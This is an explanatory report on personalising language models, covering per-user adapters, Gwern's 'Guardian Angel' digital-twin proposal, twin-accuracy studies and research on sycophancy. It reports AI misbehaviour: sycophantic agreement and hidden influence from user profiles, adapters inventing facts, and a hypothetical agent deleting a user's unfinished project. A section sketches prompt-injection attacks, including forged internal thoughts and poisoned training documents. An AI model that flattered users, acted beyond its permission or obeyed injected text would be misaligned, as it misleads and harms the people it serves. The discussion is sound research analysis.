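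In theory, choosing questions well can reduce the number needed by much more. Suppose a user's ideal answer has a length between 0 and 1,024 words. If each question halves the remaining range and the user always answers consistently, ten questions are enough to find the length to within a word. It would take hundreds of random questions to do the same. Real people are inconsistent and their tastes have several dimensions, which is probably why the measured reduction is closer to threefold.

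In the essay *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025), a pseudonymous American writer on AI, makes a broader case for asking the user questions. Records of ordinary life soon become repetitive, because people rarely do unusual things or explain their deeper preferences unprompted. Millions of words of old email may never touch on a subject that a good interviewer would raise in an hour. Gwern has a language model read an essay or interview, draft many questions, write several possible replies to each, and then choose the most interesting question. A question isn't worth asking if its imagined replies are all alike. Gwern finds the questions demanding enough to need a break after answering, but gives no measurement of how much a model learns from the answers.

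### Training a small adapter

Reward models need comparisons that users have to make specifically for training. Most people already have emails, reviews or posts, and a model can learn from these directly through fine-tuning. Changing all of a large model's weights would mean storing a full copy for each user, which low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids.

Much of a language model consists of large matrices, which are grids of weights. Take a matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It holds 16,777,216 weights. LoRA leaves all of them as they are and adds a correction:

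*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

*B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as the original matrix, but together they hold only 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as the original. The shared dimension, 8, is called the rank. It limits the correction to eight independent directions, so the adapter can adjust the model's behaviour but has little capacity to change it fundamentally. Training adjusts *A* and *B* until the model predicts the user's text better. A per-user adapter is a set of such pairs, one for each matrix the designer chooses to correct.

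Training usually has two stages. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes the first, in which developers use data from all users to adapt the model to a task, such as writing headlines. In the second, they train it on one person's data. Without the first stage, the model would have to use that person's short history to learn both what a headline is and how that person writes one.

*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison with retrieval using LaMP, a standard set of personalisation tests built from people's real ratings, articles and posts. All the systems in the table below start from the same model after the first stage of training. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words an answer shares with what the person wrote.

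| Task | No personal data | Retrieval | Private adapter | Shared parts (LINEUP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging films (accuracy) | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| Categorising news (accuracy) | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Predicting star ratings (average error, lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Writing headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Titling research papers (ROUGE-1) | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
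| Paraphrasing tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

Private adapters beat retrieval on five of the six tasks, by margins ranging from almost nothing on tweets to nearly 7 points on film tags. The base model was Llama-2-7B, released in 2023. A current model would probably make better use of retrieved examples, so the adapters' advantage may be smaller today.

Each private adapter in this comparison had 4.19 million numbers, which is what 64 matrices of the size above would need at rank 8. At two bytes per number, that is about 8.4 megabytes per user, or 8.6 gigabytes for 1,024 users. A small service can afford that much storage, but it also has to run a training job for every user.

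### How much of an adapter is personal?

Sui and colleagues suspected that private adapters learn many of the same things. To check, they found the 32 directions that one group of users' adapters had most in common, then measured how much of other users' adapters lay along them. These directions are only 0.8% of the space, but they accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes. Part of this overlap has nothing to do with tastes, since the shared directions still captured a good deal when the researchers shuffled the data among made-up users. The share was 14 to 21 percentage points higher for real users.

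The LINEUP system uses the overlap by learning a bank of 32 small corrections from many people. It uses a new user's history to choose the relevant corrections, weights a few of them to suit the current question, and then makes a final adjustment controlled by eight numbers. It trains only these eight numbers for each user, and they take up 16 bytes. The whole system needs about 151 megabytes for 1,024 users.

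Most of LINEUP's benefit came from finding out which known patterns a person fits, and very little from learning anything unique to them. When the researchers removed the final adjustment, accuracy on film tags fell only from 64.5% to 63.4%. When they also replaced the history-based selection with a random one, accuracy fell to 49.7%, close to the unpersonalised model's 47.0%.

This also helps people with little history. Given a single past example, LINEUP categorised news with 80.6% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for a private adapter and 78.3% with no personal data. One example is too little to train the adapter's millions of numbers.

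A hypernetwork, a network that produces another network's weights, also avoids separate training. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed for phones, which can run a small language model but lack the memory to fine-tune it. The hypernetwork generates a complete adapter from a few of the user's texts in one pass. Developers train it once on many other people's data, partly by training it to reproduce a model's behaviour when a person's examples are in the prompt. Once the adapter exists, the phone no longer needs the user's examples in the prompt, which frees space in the context window and makes replies faster.

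Augenstein and colleagues compared the hypernetwork with individually trained adapters and with examples in the prompt, using models of one and two billion weights. The hypernetwork had the best or nearly the best ROUGE-1 score in every test. In almost all configurations for product reviews and Reddit posts, more than three quarters of users got a better score with it than with an unpersonalised adapter. However, the ranking depends on the measure. Examples in the prompt gave the worst ROUGE-1 scores but the best token-by-token predictions of the user's text.

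Shared parts work well for people who resemble somebody in the training data. Augenstein and colleagues expect them to serve an "iconoclastic" user poorly, and think only individual fine-tuning would help such a person much. Gârbacea's argument was about people whom the average fails, and some of them may not fit the shared patterns either.

### Good style, invented facts

Scores like these combine different abilities. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tests style and facts separately and finds that adapters and retrieval have nearly opposite strengths.

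To study style, Deng trained a separate adapter on the writing of each of 50 amateur authors and measured how well the model predicted more of that author's writing. On average, the adapters raised the probability of the author's actual next token by a factor of about 1.6, while retrieval raised it by a factor of 1.06. The effect was less clear in finished text, where a language model comparing passages blind preferred the adapter's version 59.8% of the time, but a judge from a different company slightly preferred retrieval. The gain in prediction also disappeared when Deng replaced the base model, Qwen3-4B, with Llama-3.1-8B.

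To test recall of facts, Deng used 50 invented people with long chat histories and asked about things the histories did or didn't contain. One question was whether a person had ever mentioned a peanut allergy, when they had not. Retrieval correctly reported no such mention 99.0% of the time. The adapters did so only 8.7% of the time, and otherwise made up a plausible answer. With retrieval, an empty search result signals that the information is missing, and the model is instructed to say so. An adapter gives no such signal, because training mixes the history into its weights.

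Retrieval scored 99.0% partly because it declined too many questions. It answered only 35.3% of those whose answers were in the history, while the adapters answered 73.7% in Deng's main results (the introduction gives 56.3%). Instructing the model with the adapter to say when it had no answer raised its score on absent facts from 8.7% to 53.3%, with almost no loss on the facts it had learned. The instruction therefore prevented about half of the invented answers, but the remaining error rate of nearly 47% is still far too high for an assistant that might be asked about allergies.

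Deng's adapters also failed a LaMP test with real data, in which the model predicts how many stars a user gave a product. They were right 31.5% of the time, while always guessing the most common rating would have been right 59.5%. About a fifth of the outputs broke the required format, for example by writing "4/5" where the test expected "4". Training on a small personal history had damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. This is a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills.

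It is less clear how easily the damage can be repaired. When Deng allowed the model to output only the digits 1 to 5, reported accuracy rose to 100%. Nobody can predict strangers' ratings perfectly, and LINEUP's average error on the same task was 0.15 stars, so the perfect score more likely reflects a flaw in the test. The private adapters that Sui and colleagues trained did well on this task, which suggests that the problem is Deng's training recipe. Sui and colleagues started from a model that could already give ratings. Deng used ranks of 64 to 128 and trained on each short history 20 times, so the model could easily have memorised it.

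A smaller rank, fewer training passes and a first stage on pooled data all reduce the risk of overfitting. But they may not protect everything the model learned earlier. Luo and colleagues warn that fine-tuning even on harmless personal data can weaken safety training. This matters for companies and for hobbyists who fine-tune models on their own messages at home.

### Learning from each new message

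An adapter trained in March knows nothing of April. Dynamic evaluation keeps the training going for as long as the user keeps writing. The model predicts the next stretch of text, compares the prediction with what the user actually wrote, and adjusts its weights slightly before moving on:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇*L*(*x*ₜ; θₜ)

Here θₜ is the weights at step *t*, *x*ₜ is the new text, and *L* is the prediction error. The gradient ∇*L* gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so each update moves the weights in the opposite direction, and η sets the size of the step. The model hardly learns if η is too small, but if it is too large, one unusual email can undo months of learning.

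Dynamic evaluation was common with the recurrent networks of the 2010s and later fell out of favour. Gwern wants to revive it for personal use. An hour spent correcting an ordinary chatbot is mostly wasted, because the chatbot keeps the corrections only as notes, if at all. With dynamic evaluation, the model trains on them. It can also ask the user when it is unsure and train on the reply, so it should need to ask each question only once. Gwern expects the benefit to be greatest for people who differ most from the model's original training text.

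Forgetting is again the first worry, and continual training gives it more time to accumulate. Gwern considers the problem largely solved by replay, which mixes a small share of general text into the personal data. The original training data is usually secret, but a public collection of web pages will do. Larger models also forget less because they have spare capacity. The supporting studies trained models on new tasks and new bodies of text, so it remains to be shown that replay works as well over years of one person's correspondence.

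A model can memorise a sentence without being able to use it. One example is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B. If the user's diary mentions that "my dentist is Dr Okafor", the model may learn to complete that sentence but still not know who Dr Okafor is when a message from the dentist arrives. It could make the connection if the sentence were in its context window. Models also handle negation poorly when they learn it through training, so they may learn the wrong thing from a diary entry about a food the user no longer eats. Gwern proposes having the model rewrite each new fact in many forms, including questions and answers, and training on all of them. This multiplies the computation needed for every message.

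According to Gwern, LoRA is enough to begin with but would eventually run out of capacity if the archive, the rewritten versions and the daily conversation ran to billions of tokens. The user then needs a full private copy of the model, and the provider can no longer spread the cost of one set of weights over many customers. Gwern suggests that designers plan for more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices. He does not measure the gain over retrieval or a fixed adapter, so it is not yet known whether the result would be worth the money.

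Personal weights also become obsolete when a provider replaces its model, which happens every few months, because an adapter fits only the model it was trained with. Gwern therefore suggests keeping a permanent log of everything the user has written, asked and corrected, and training each new model on the whole log.

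## Can a model that imitates its user be trusted to act for them?

Gwern wants a personally trained model, which he calls a Guardian Angel, to imitate one person's personality, values and preferences closely enough to work for that person and screen their messages. Part of the idea came from trying to phone his great-aunt, whose voicemail was always full. Her daughter explained that this was deliberate. There were so many phone scams that the great-aunt no longer trusted herself to take calls, so the daughter screened them all. Gwern expects AI-written fraud to put him in the same position within a few years, and he wants a model to do the screening for him.

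### The complaint against assistants

Gwern argues that assistants such as ChatGPT serve the companies that own them, which stand to earn more by replacing workers than by making them somewhat more productive. The reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, which implies that if a share *s* of a job has to wait for a person, faster machines can make the whole job at most 1/*s* times faster. A programmer who must do a tenth of the work herself can finish at most ten times faster, however many AI agents she runs, so her employer has a reason to replace her.

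His other complaints concern the assistant persona. He thinks post-training has made models worse at sounding like anybody else, and that GPT-3 imitated him better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, although the newer model had millions more of his words to draw on. He also says assistants put little effort into tasks with no checkable answer. When he corrects one, it makes the smallest change that will satisfy him, without following through on what else the correction implies.

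These are one writer's impressions, and he offers no blind comparison to support them. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, responding to Gwern's essay, suggested that AI companies have simply concentrated on coding, and that a company that worked on prose might fix the style without a digital twin. This seems plausible for the complaints about writing, but it does not address the economic argument.

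### How a Guardian Angel would work

The model trains on everything available about its user, including emails, chat logs and past sessions. It then keeps learning through dynamic evaluation and by asking the user questions. Gwern suggests deciding when to ask by running several separately trained copies and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Over time, the questions should fall to a few hard ones a day.

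Asking the user matters because an agent that learns only from records can make one mistake, land in a situation the records don't cover, and then go badly wrong. If it errs with probability ε at each step of a task with *T* steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to ε*T*². DAgger, a training method that Gwern cites, has an expert supply the right action in situations the learner has itself reached. The number of mistakes then grows in proportion to ε*T*, provided that mistakes are easy to correct. With an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, that means about one bad step instead of about 100. Some mistakes, such as deleting an archive, are hard to correct, so the system would have to ask before taking some actions. The guarantee also covers only how closely the agent matches the expert, so the agent may not do any better than the user.

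Gwern sets out three principles. "Enhancement" means that the system must make its user more capable and must not replace the user for somebody else's benefit. "Mental sovereignty" means that the designers must not steer the user in any direction that does not come from the user, so they must not build a company's ethical code into the system. "Self-actualisation" means that the system should help users develop their ideals and personality, which gives it something better to imitate.

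The first principle is hard to guarantee, because a twin good enough to do its owner's job is also good enough for an employer to keep using after the owner leaves. For protection, Gwern relies mainly on having a public benefit corporation, controlled by its founders, sell subscriptions to users.

Gwern also lists goals the designers should reject. One is engagement, the time people spend with a product. Every interaction takes effort from the user, and he counts it as either a question the system should have been able to answer or work it failed to do. He rejects full autonomy too, because a system that never asks the user questions is probably overconfident.

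He rejects public benchmarks because no leaderboard can measure whether a system understands one person. He would instead track how well it predicts that person's text, how many of its drafts the person endorses and how heavily they edit them. Endorsement is a weak measure by itself, since the user might have been just as happy with a draft from an unpersonalised model. Mixing in unlabelled drafts from such a model would show how much the personal training had added.

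The third goal Gwern rejects is "brand safety", which means keeping a product polite and inoffensive to protect its maker's reputation. A faithful imitation has to be as rude or heretical as its user, and he adds that the user's ethics are not the developer's problem. On Hacker News, one reader of Gwern's essay asked what would happen if someone trained such a model on a successful scammer. Another replied that it would amplify the scamming, and presumably also other people's ability to avoid scams. That protection would come later for people like Gwern's great-aunt, who would be among the last to get a model because he plans to sell first to chief executives and researchers who can afford the high price.

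### A prototype with one user

Gwern planned to test the idea on himself in the summer of 2026 with a "Gwern Branwen Transformer". He would fine-tune an existing model with fewer than 100 billion weights on about a gigabyte of his own text, including over a million chat messages and roughly five million words from his website. He could then measure how well each copy of the model predicted recent comments he had kept out of the training data, and drop the worst ones.

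The goal is to make him 100 times more productive. He now writes less than one good piece a month, so this would mean up to three a day, each with about 160 minutes of his attention. An early sign of success would be the model turning a one-sentence topic into an essay he could publish unchanged. As of October 2026, his essay reports no results from the prototype, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere. He is an unusually favourable subject, since few people have archived so much of their own writing. He argues that if the method fails for him, it will fail for everybody, but a success would not show that it works for someone with a few hundred emails.

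### Is a copy an ally?

An agent who acts for someone else, the principal, usually has interests of their own. An estate agent, for example, may prefer a quick sale to a good price. Gwern proposes giving the agent the principal's values, and writes that a Guardian Angel is therefore "by definition" allied with its user.

Gwern also posted his essay on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter objected that some preferences refer to the person who holds them. If Maria wants a promotion, a model that copies her preference might have the goal of getting Maria promoted or of getting itself promoted. Her emails can't show which, because both goals predict the same words as long as Maria is the only one writing. The difference matters once the model acts as a separate agent, because "I" could then refer to the model, and it could compete with Maria just as two people with the same ambition can easily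 be rivals.

Gwern cites cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a framework that avoids this problem, because the agent tries to find out what a person wants and succeeds only when the person gets it. A robot that learns that its owner likes coffee makes coffee for the owner and doesn't start wanting it too. But training a model to predict Maria's next word creates a model that uses "I" as Maria does, without giving it the goal of getting her what she wants. Gwern also defines a person by their personality, values and preferences, and by that definition a good copy has much the same claim to be Maria as she has. Designers would therefore have to build in loyalty to the original person and test for it separately.

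The same commenter on Gwern's essay also objected that a Guardian Angel is supposed to reproduce its user's work "but with higher quality", and imitation alone does not improve the work. A model that perfectly predicts a careless writer will be careless. To do better, it has to depart from the user's record, and something has to determine which departures the user would welcome. The commenter argued that a reliable way to make a copied person smarter without corrupting the copy's values would solve most of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The assistant persona has faults of its own, but it is a single character that researchers can study and correct together.

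Gwern concedes that his proposal doesn't solve alignment in general. He thinks it is enough if any drift in values is too slow to matter within one lifetime and the system keeps asking the user. Some of the higher quality would also come from more work, since a model can read more sources and criticise more drafts than he has patience for. His answer is reasonable for essays, which he reads before publishing. It is less reassuring for everyday decisions, where the system might make 1,000 and ask about only five, leaving the other 995 unchecked.

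### Would it resist malicious instructions?

An assistant reads its user's instructions and a stranger's email in the same context window. In a prompt injection attack, the stranger hides an instruction in the email, such as "send me the saved passwords", and the assistant may obey. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy, because one party tricks it into using powers it holds on another's behalf.

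Gwern speculates that a Guardian Angel would be much harder to trick than an ordinary assistant. An assistant must be ready to do almost anything for anyone, so an odd request might be legitimate. A model acting for one particular person, who has no reason to send passwords to a Russian address, could treat a request to do so as text it has read rather than an instruction to follow, as people generally do with phishing emails.

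A LessWrong commenter on Gwern's essay agreed that this crude attack would fail but expected other attacks to replace it. The commenter argued that any persona is a thin layer over a model that continues text to fit what came before. If the Guardian Angel often reflects on its own preferences, an attacker could pose as a new source of information about them, or offer to teach it to reflect better. Another commenter suggested that attackers could feed the model forged internal thoughts and false claims about the date or its current role.

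With continual training, a malicious document could enter the training data and keep influencing the model after the conversation ends, a risk that an ordinary chatbot doesn't have. Gwern's permanent log would help, since the owner could delete the document and retrain, but only after noticing the problem. The comparison with human readers is only partly reassuring, because people also fall for scams. Gwern's great-aunt stopped answering the phone for this reason, and a faithful copy of her might be just as easy to fool.

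Nobody in the debate offers an experiment, though one would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could train a model on one person, then try the same attacks on it and on the assistant version of the same model, letting the attackers adapt to each. Until somebody does this, limiting what the system can do seems safer than relying on its sense of identity. Another commenter proposed dividing the twin into "partials" with narrow powers, like a limited power of attorney. A partial that handles legal papers, for example, could not buy anything.

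### Which wants should it copy?

Even a perfectly loyal and secure copy would need to know what its user wants, and people want incompatible things. A commenter on Gwern's essay gave the example of a woman addicted to online sports betting. A Guardian Angel could find her better odds or help her stop, and either would serve something she wants. Wants can also change over time, as when someone in a failing marriage wants help to stay and, a month later, help to leave.

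A model trained to predict its user's next action will favour the user's habits. The woman's records contain hundreds of bets and perhaps a few late-night messages about giving up, so the model will predict another bet. A different commenter described an agent that deletes an unfinished project because it correctly predicts that the user will never complete it, even though the user wanted to keep it. Predicting accurately what people will do does not give an agent permission to do it for them.

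Gwern's third principle instead favours the person the user is trying to become, but he doesn't explain how training would give the few messages more weight than the many bets. Asking her doesn't fully solve this, because she may answer differently on Monday morning than during Saturday's match.

A defender of Gwern's idea on LessWrong replied that users could set the priorities themselves, the system could revise its understanding with their consent, communities could share good practice, and companies could build in fixed limits. The defender admitted that these measures would almost certainly not solve everything. Fixed limits also conflict with mental sovereignty, since the company would set them.

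Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note on AI that helps people make better decisions, says recommendation systems should serve people's considered values and the choices they endorse in the long run. Under that rule, the woman would get help to stop betting. The difficulty is who decides which of her values are the considered ones. One answer that leaves her in charge is to let her set a rule in advance, such as no betting help at weekends, and require a delay before she can cancel it. This suits an addiction better than a marriage, where a promise to stay could later trap the person who made it.

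### Imitation, help and dependence

Some of Gwern's critics on LessWrong liked personal models but thought imitation was the wrong aim. One argued that people are better at handling unfamiliar situations and choosing a direction, while models are faster and have broader general knowledge. A model that learns to be like its user gives up some of this advantage. A reader on Hacker News wanted two systems, a twin that learns alongside the user and a tutor that acts as a conscience. Another LessWrong commenter proposed a "Guardian Devil" that argues against the user's plans.

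Gwern writes of higher quality, so he wants more than a plain copy, and the disagreement is partly about where to start. Imitation gives the model a detailed picture of its user's taste, which is useful for drafting letters, but it is a poor starting point for advice, where the user needs to hear something they would not have thought of.

Another LessWrong critic asked whether Guardian Angels would speed up human disempowerment by doing most of their owners' thinking. A respondent answered that people can choose to delegate only what they consider rote, and that programmers who use AI agents still make many decisions about the code. The respondent conceded that very capable systems might disempower people in the end, and had no encouraging answer to that. Gwern thinks that workers who reject such tools will lose their place to autonomous AI anyway, and that a person who answers a few hard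 questions a day keeps more control than one who approves hundreds of trivial actions. People may pay closer attention when they have fewer decisions to make, but they could lose the judgement they need for the hard questions if they stop handling the easy ones.

He would extend delegation to politics, where a Guardian Angel could take part in public decisions for its user and consult the user only when unsure. A model of the whole United States Congress could simulate a debate within minutes. How much is lost by delegating depends on how often the twin would make the same decision as its user.

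### How closely today's twins match people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built AI twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life story and views on society. Participants then answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They answered the same questions again two weeks later, which showed how consistent their answers were.

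The 2024 version became known for a normalised accuracy of 85%, measured against the participants' own consistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives a figure of about 70% when the model has only demographic facts. Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the newer results for the General Social Survey and the normalised figures calculated from them.

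| Source of the answers | Matches the person's answer | Share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin given demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin given interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the same answer scores 75% on the normalised scale, so 92% is less impressive than it sounds. The best of these twins closes about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency. That is still a real gain, and the twins did not achieve it simply by repeating answers they had been given, because the researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview or other survey questions.

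A model can get most of the gain from little material. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcript with a list of facts, which removed the person's way of speaking, accuracy was 68.7%. These results support Gwern's belief that a few well-chosen questions can reveal a lot about a person. They give less support for training a model on every email that person has written, at least for predicting survey answers.

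The economic games are closer to what a Guardian Angel would do, because the participants had money at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions of twins with interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for twins with only demographic facts and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Two hours of conversation therefore did not improve predictions of what people did with money. The twins tended to choose what would earn the most, and the participants often did not. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may capture how people see themselves without showing how they behave when incentives change.

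### When the questions are new

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins on a wider range of questions, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. They gave each twin its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then asked both the twin and the person new questions about topics such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and sharing news. They scored each twin by how close its answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one sixth of the range, so it scores 0.833.

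| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 personal answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The detailed twins were no more accurate than the demographic ones, within the margin of error, but their correlation was higher, meaning they were better at predicting who would score above whom. For example, if two people answer 2 and 4 and their twins answer 3 and 5, the order is right but each twin is a point off. For someone who wants a model to act for them, how closely it matches their own answer matters more than whether it ranks them correctly against other people.

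The twins' answers were also closer to the model's default answers than to those of the people they represented. An earlier study of the same participants had found that twins predicted people's answers 88% as accurately as people reproduced their own. It did not compare them with twins built from demographics alone, so it could not show whether the personal data added much. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political questions, and lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or views far from the centre. These people would lose the most if they let such a twin vote for them.

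Park and colleagues report a better result. Their best twins agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64%, and the gaps by education and income were no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency. The newer model may explain part of the difference. The questions probably explain some of it too, because survey answers are good evidence about other survey answers. Peng and colleagues asked about a wider mix of situations, and a Guardian Angel would face an even wider one.

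Neither study tests Gwern's design directly. The main twins in both were ordinary chatbots with personal information in the prompt, the method he thinks fails. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model and reached 75.2% on the social survey, but they trained it on other people's answers to the same questions rather than training a separate model on each person's lifetime of writing. The twins in the tables also had to answer every question, whereas a Guardian Angel could pass the doubtful ones to its user. Its usefulness would depend heavily on whether it could tell which answers were doubtful, because otherwise the user would have to check them all.

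*Screencasts could be scalable data evals for single user*, a follow-up post on LessWrong, proposes a test based on behaviour instead of questionnaires. The author has recorded about eight hours of their screen and wants to see whether a model can predict which of ten tweets they will open, or which parts of a technical paper they will read. The post reports no results yet. The test could follow one person for a year at a storage cost of under $150, and it would measure habits that interviews miss. It would also need the user's own judgement, because people open many tweets they later wish they had skipped.

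## Does knowing the user make a model more agreeable and less accurate?

A digital twin is supposed to share its user's opinions, but an assistant with the same information sometimes has to contradict them. Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or mirroring the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms, which can occur in the same answer. Agreement sycophancy flatters the user's self-image, as when a chatbot tells someone who has behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. Perspective sycophancy slants an answer towards the user's outlook without necessarily endorsing it, as when a conservative and a liberal get different accounts of the same tax policy.

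### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues recruited 38 students at American colleges to use the study's chatbot for two weeks, asking it the questions they would normally ask a chatbot. It ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept all of each student's messages in one long conversation, which averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens. Topics included coursework, food, travel, money and the students' own wellbeing.

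To measure agreement sycophancy, the researchers took ten stories from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers judge who was at fault. In all ten, the forum had blamed the person telling the story. The researchers rewrote each story so that it could plausibly have come from any student, ended it with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and gave it to five models. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it contained no suggestion that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

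The models answered under four conditions: with no context, with unrelated machine-generated chats about facts and writing tasks, with the student's actual conversation, and with a memory profile that a model had extracted from that conversation, plus an instruction to personalise the answer. The unrelated chats were as long as the student's conversation but contained nothing personal.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the user's conversation | Change with a memory profile |
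|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The paper reports these changes as percentages, but they are percentage points, estimated by regression. Gemini therefore excused the user in roughly 75% of its answers, up from 30%.

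On three of the models, a memory profile had more effect than the conversation it came from, even though it contains less information, so the amount of personal information cannot explain the difference. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise caused it, but they did not test that instruction separately from the profile. They also could not test the memory in commercial chatbots, which may use different instructions.

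Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user, since the unrelated chats raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because it produced gibberish with some contexts, so the researchers had to discard 55% of its unrelated chats and 38% of its student conversations. The students' gender and politics made no significant difference to any model's advice. How accurately the model inferred their personality also made no significant difference in the two models where the researchers measured it. The models seem to have become more agreeable in general, without tailoring their advice to what each student wanted to hear.

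### Mirroring a user's politics

Perspective sycophancy requires some knowledge of the user. Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain one policy that the American government could adopt on each of ten topics, including immigration and taxes. Each student compared two answers, one written with their conversation in the context window and one without, and rated from 1 to 4 how close each came to their own politics.

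On average, the conversation made no significant difference, probably because questions about coursework and recipes often reveal little about politics, and a model cannot mirror a view it has not identified. To check this, the researchers had each model describe the student's politics and asked the student how accurate the description was. They coded the answers from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. Each extra point of accuracy was associated with an increase in perceived closeness of 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. A very accurate description therefore corresponded to a model being perceived as closer to the student's views than one that declined to guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

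The same students gave both ratings, so part of this link may come from students who rate everything generously. The shift is small, and the study did not track whether it changed anyone's politics.

### Needless details and missing options

Answers can also get worse in ways that have little to do with agreement. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* introduces a set of tests called PRISK and applies it to 13 models. Each test pairs a question with a user profile and invented past conversations. The profile has ten attributes, such as age, job, health, emotional state and preferences, and the conversations are related to the question but do not help answer it. The models answer with the profile, with the conversations, with both and with neither.

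PRISK measures irrelevant personalisation, narrowing and sycophancy. For irrelevant personalisation, a language model grades each answer from 1 to 5 on how much needless detail about the user it includes. For example, an answer to an arithmetic problem might open with advice about stress. For narrowing, the researchers collected about twenty possible answers to each of 100 open questions, marked those that would be useful to a particular user, and measured what share of the useful ones the tested model offered. For sycophancy, a language model grades how much closer the personalised answer is to the user's preferences than a general answer.

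The paper converts all three measures to a 0–100 scale and reports average degradations of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7% across the 13 models.

| Measure | A score of 100 means | No personal information | Profile and memory | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant personalisation | No needless details about the user | 100.0 | 54.0 | 45.9 |
| Narrowing | Every useful option offered | 81.3 | 39.6 | 41.7 |
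| Sycophancy | No drift towards the user's preferences | 86.9 | 25.3 | 61.7 |

The reported percentages are points on the grader's five-step scale, so the sycophancy figure of 61.7% means about two and a half steps, not that 61.7% of answers became wrong. Factual accuracy fell much less. Adding a profile to questions about school mathematics, common sense and general knowledge lowered accuracy by at most 4.3%.

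The sycophancy score also measures change in a model's answers, so a model that flatters everyone can score well. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.8 without personal information, even though without a profile it sided with the user in 67.5% of cases where the user was clearly at fault.

Profiles caused most of the harm, and memories had a smaller effect. Reversing the preference recorded in a profile, for example from favouring A to favouring B, switched 94.8% of the answers to the opposite side. This is good evidence that the answers depended on the stated preference.

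Narrowing may be the hardest of these problems for a user to notice, because nothing in the answer shows what is missing. Models left out different useful options depending on the user's gender, age and physical health, often in line with stereotypes.

### When the notes contain a mistake

Personal information can also be wrong. Writer, a company that sells AI products to businesses, has published two papers on what happens when an assistant's context contains a user's mistaken belief. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, but both papers describe their methods in enough detail for readers to check the main claims against the results.

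Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, gave eight models questions about companies' financial filings. For each question, they invented beliefs, preferences or habits of the user that pointed to a wrong answer and added them to the prompt. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 83% to 24%. Both scored 83% when the added context was neutral. But GPT-5.2's accuracy stayed at 87% when the user explicitly rejected its answer and proposed a wrong one.

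Some of these "errors" may be reasonable. An analyst who always leaves one-off costs out of profit might want the assistant to do the same, as long as it tells her. Zhao and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model acknowledged the influence. In a harder test, where models used tools and got the user's belief from a memory lookup, four of the eight models failed to acknowledge the influence in at least 95% of their wrong answers. Writer's own summary, *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026), puts the rate above 90% for "most models", but the paper's figures support this for only half the models.

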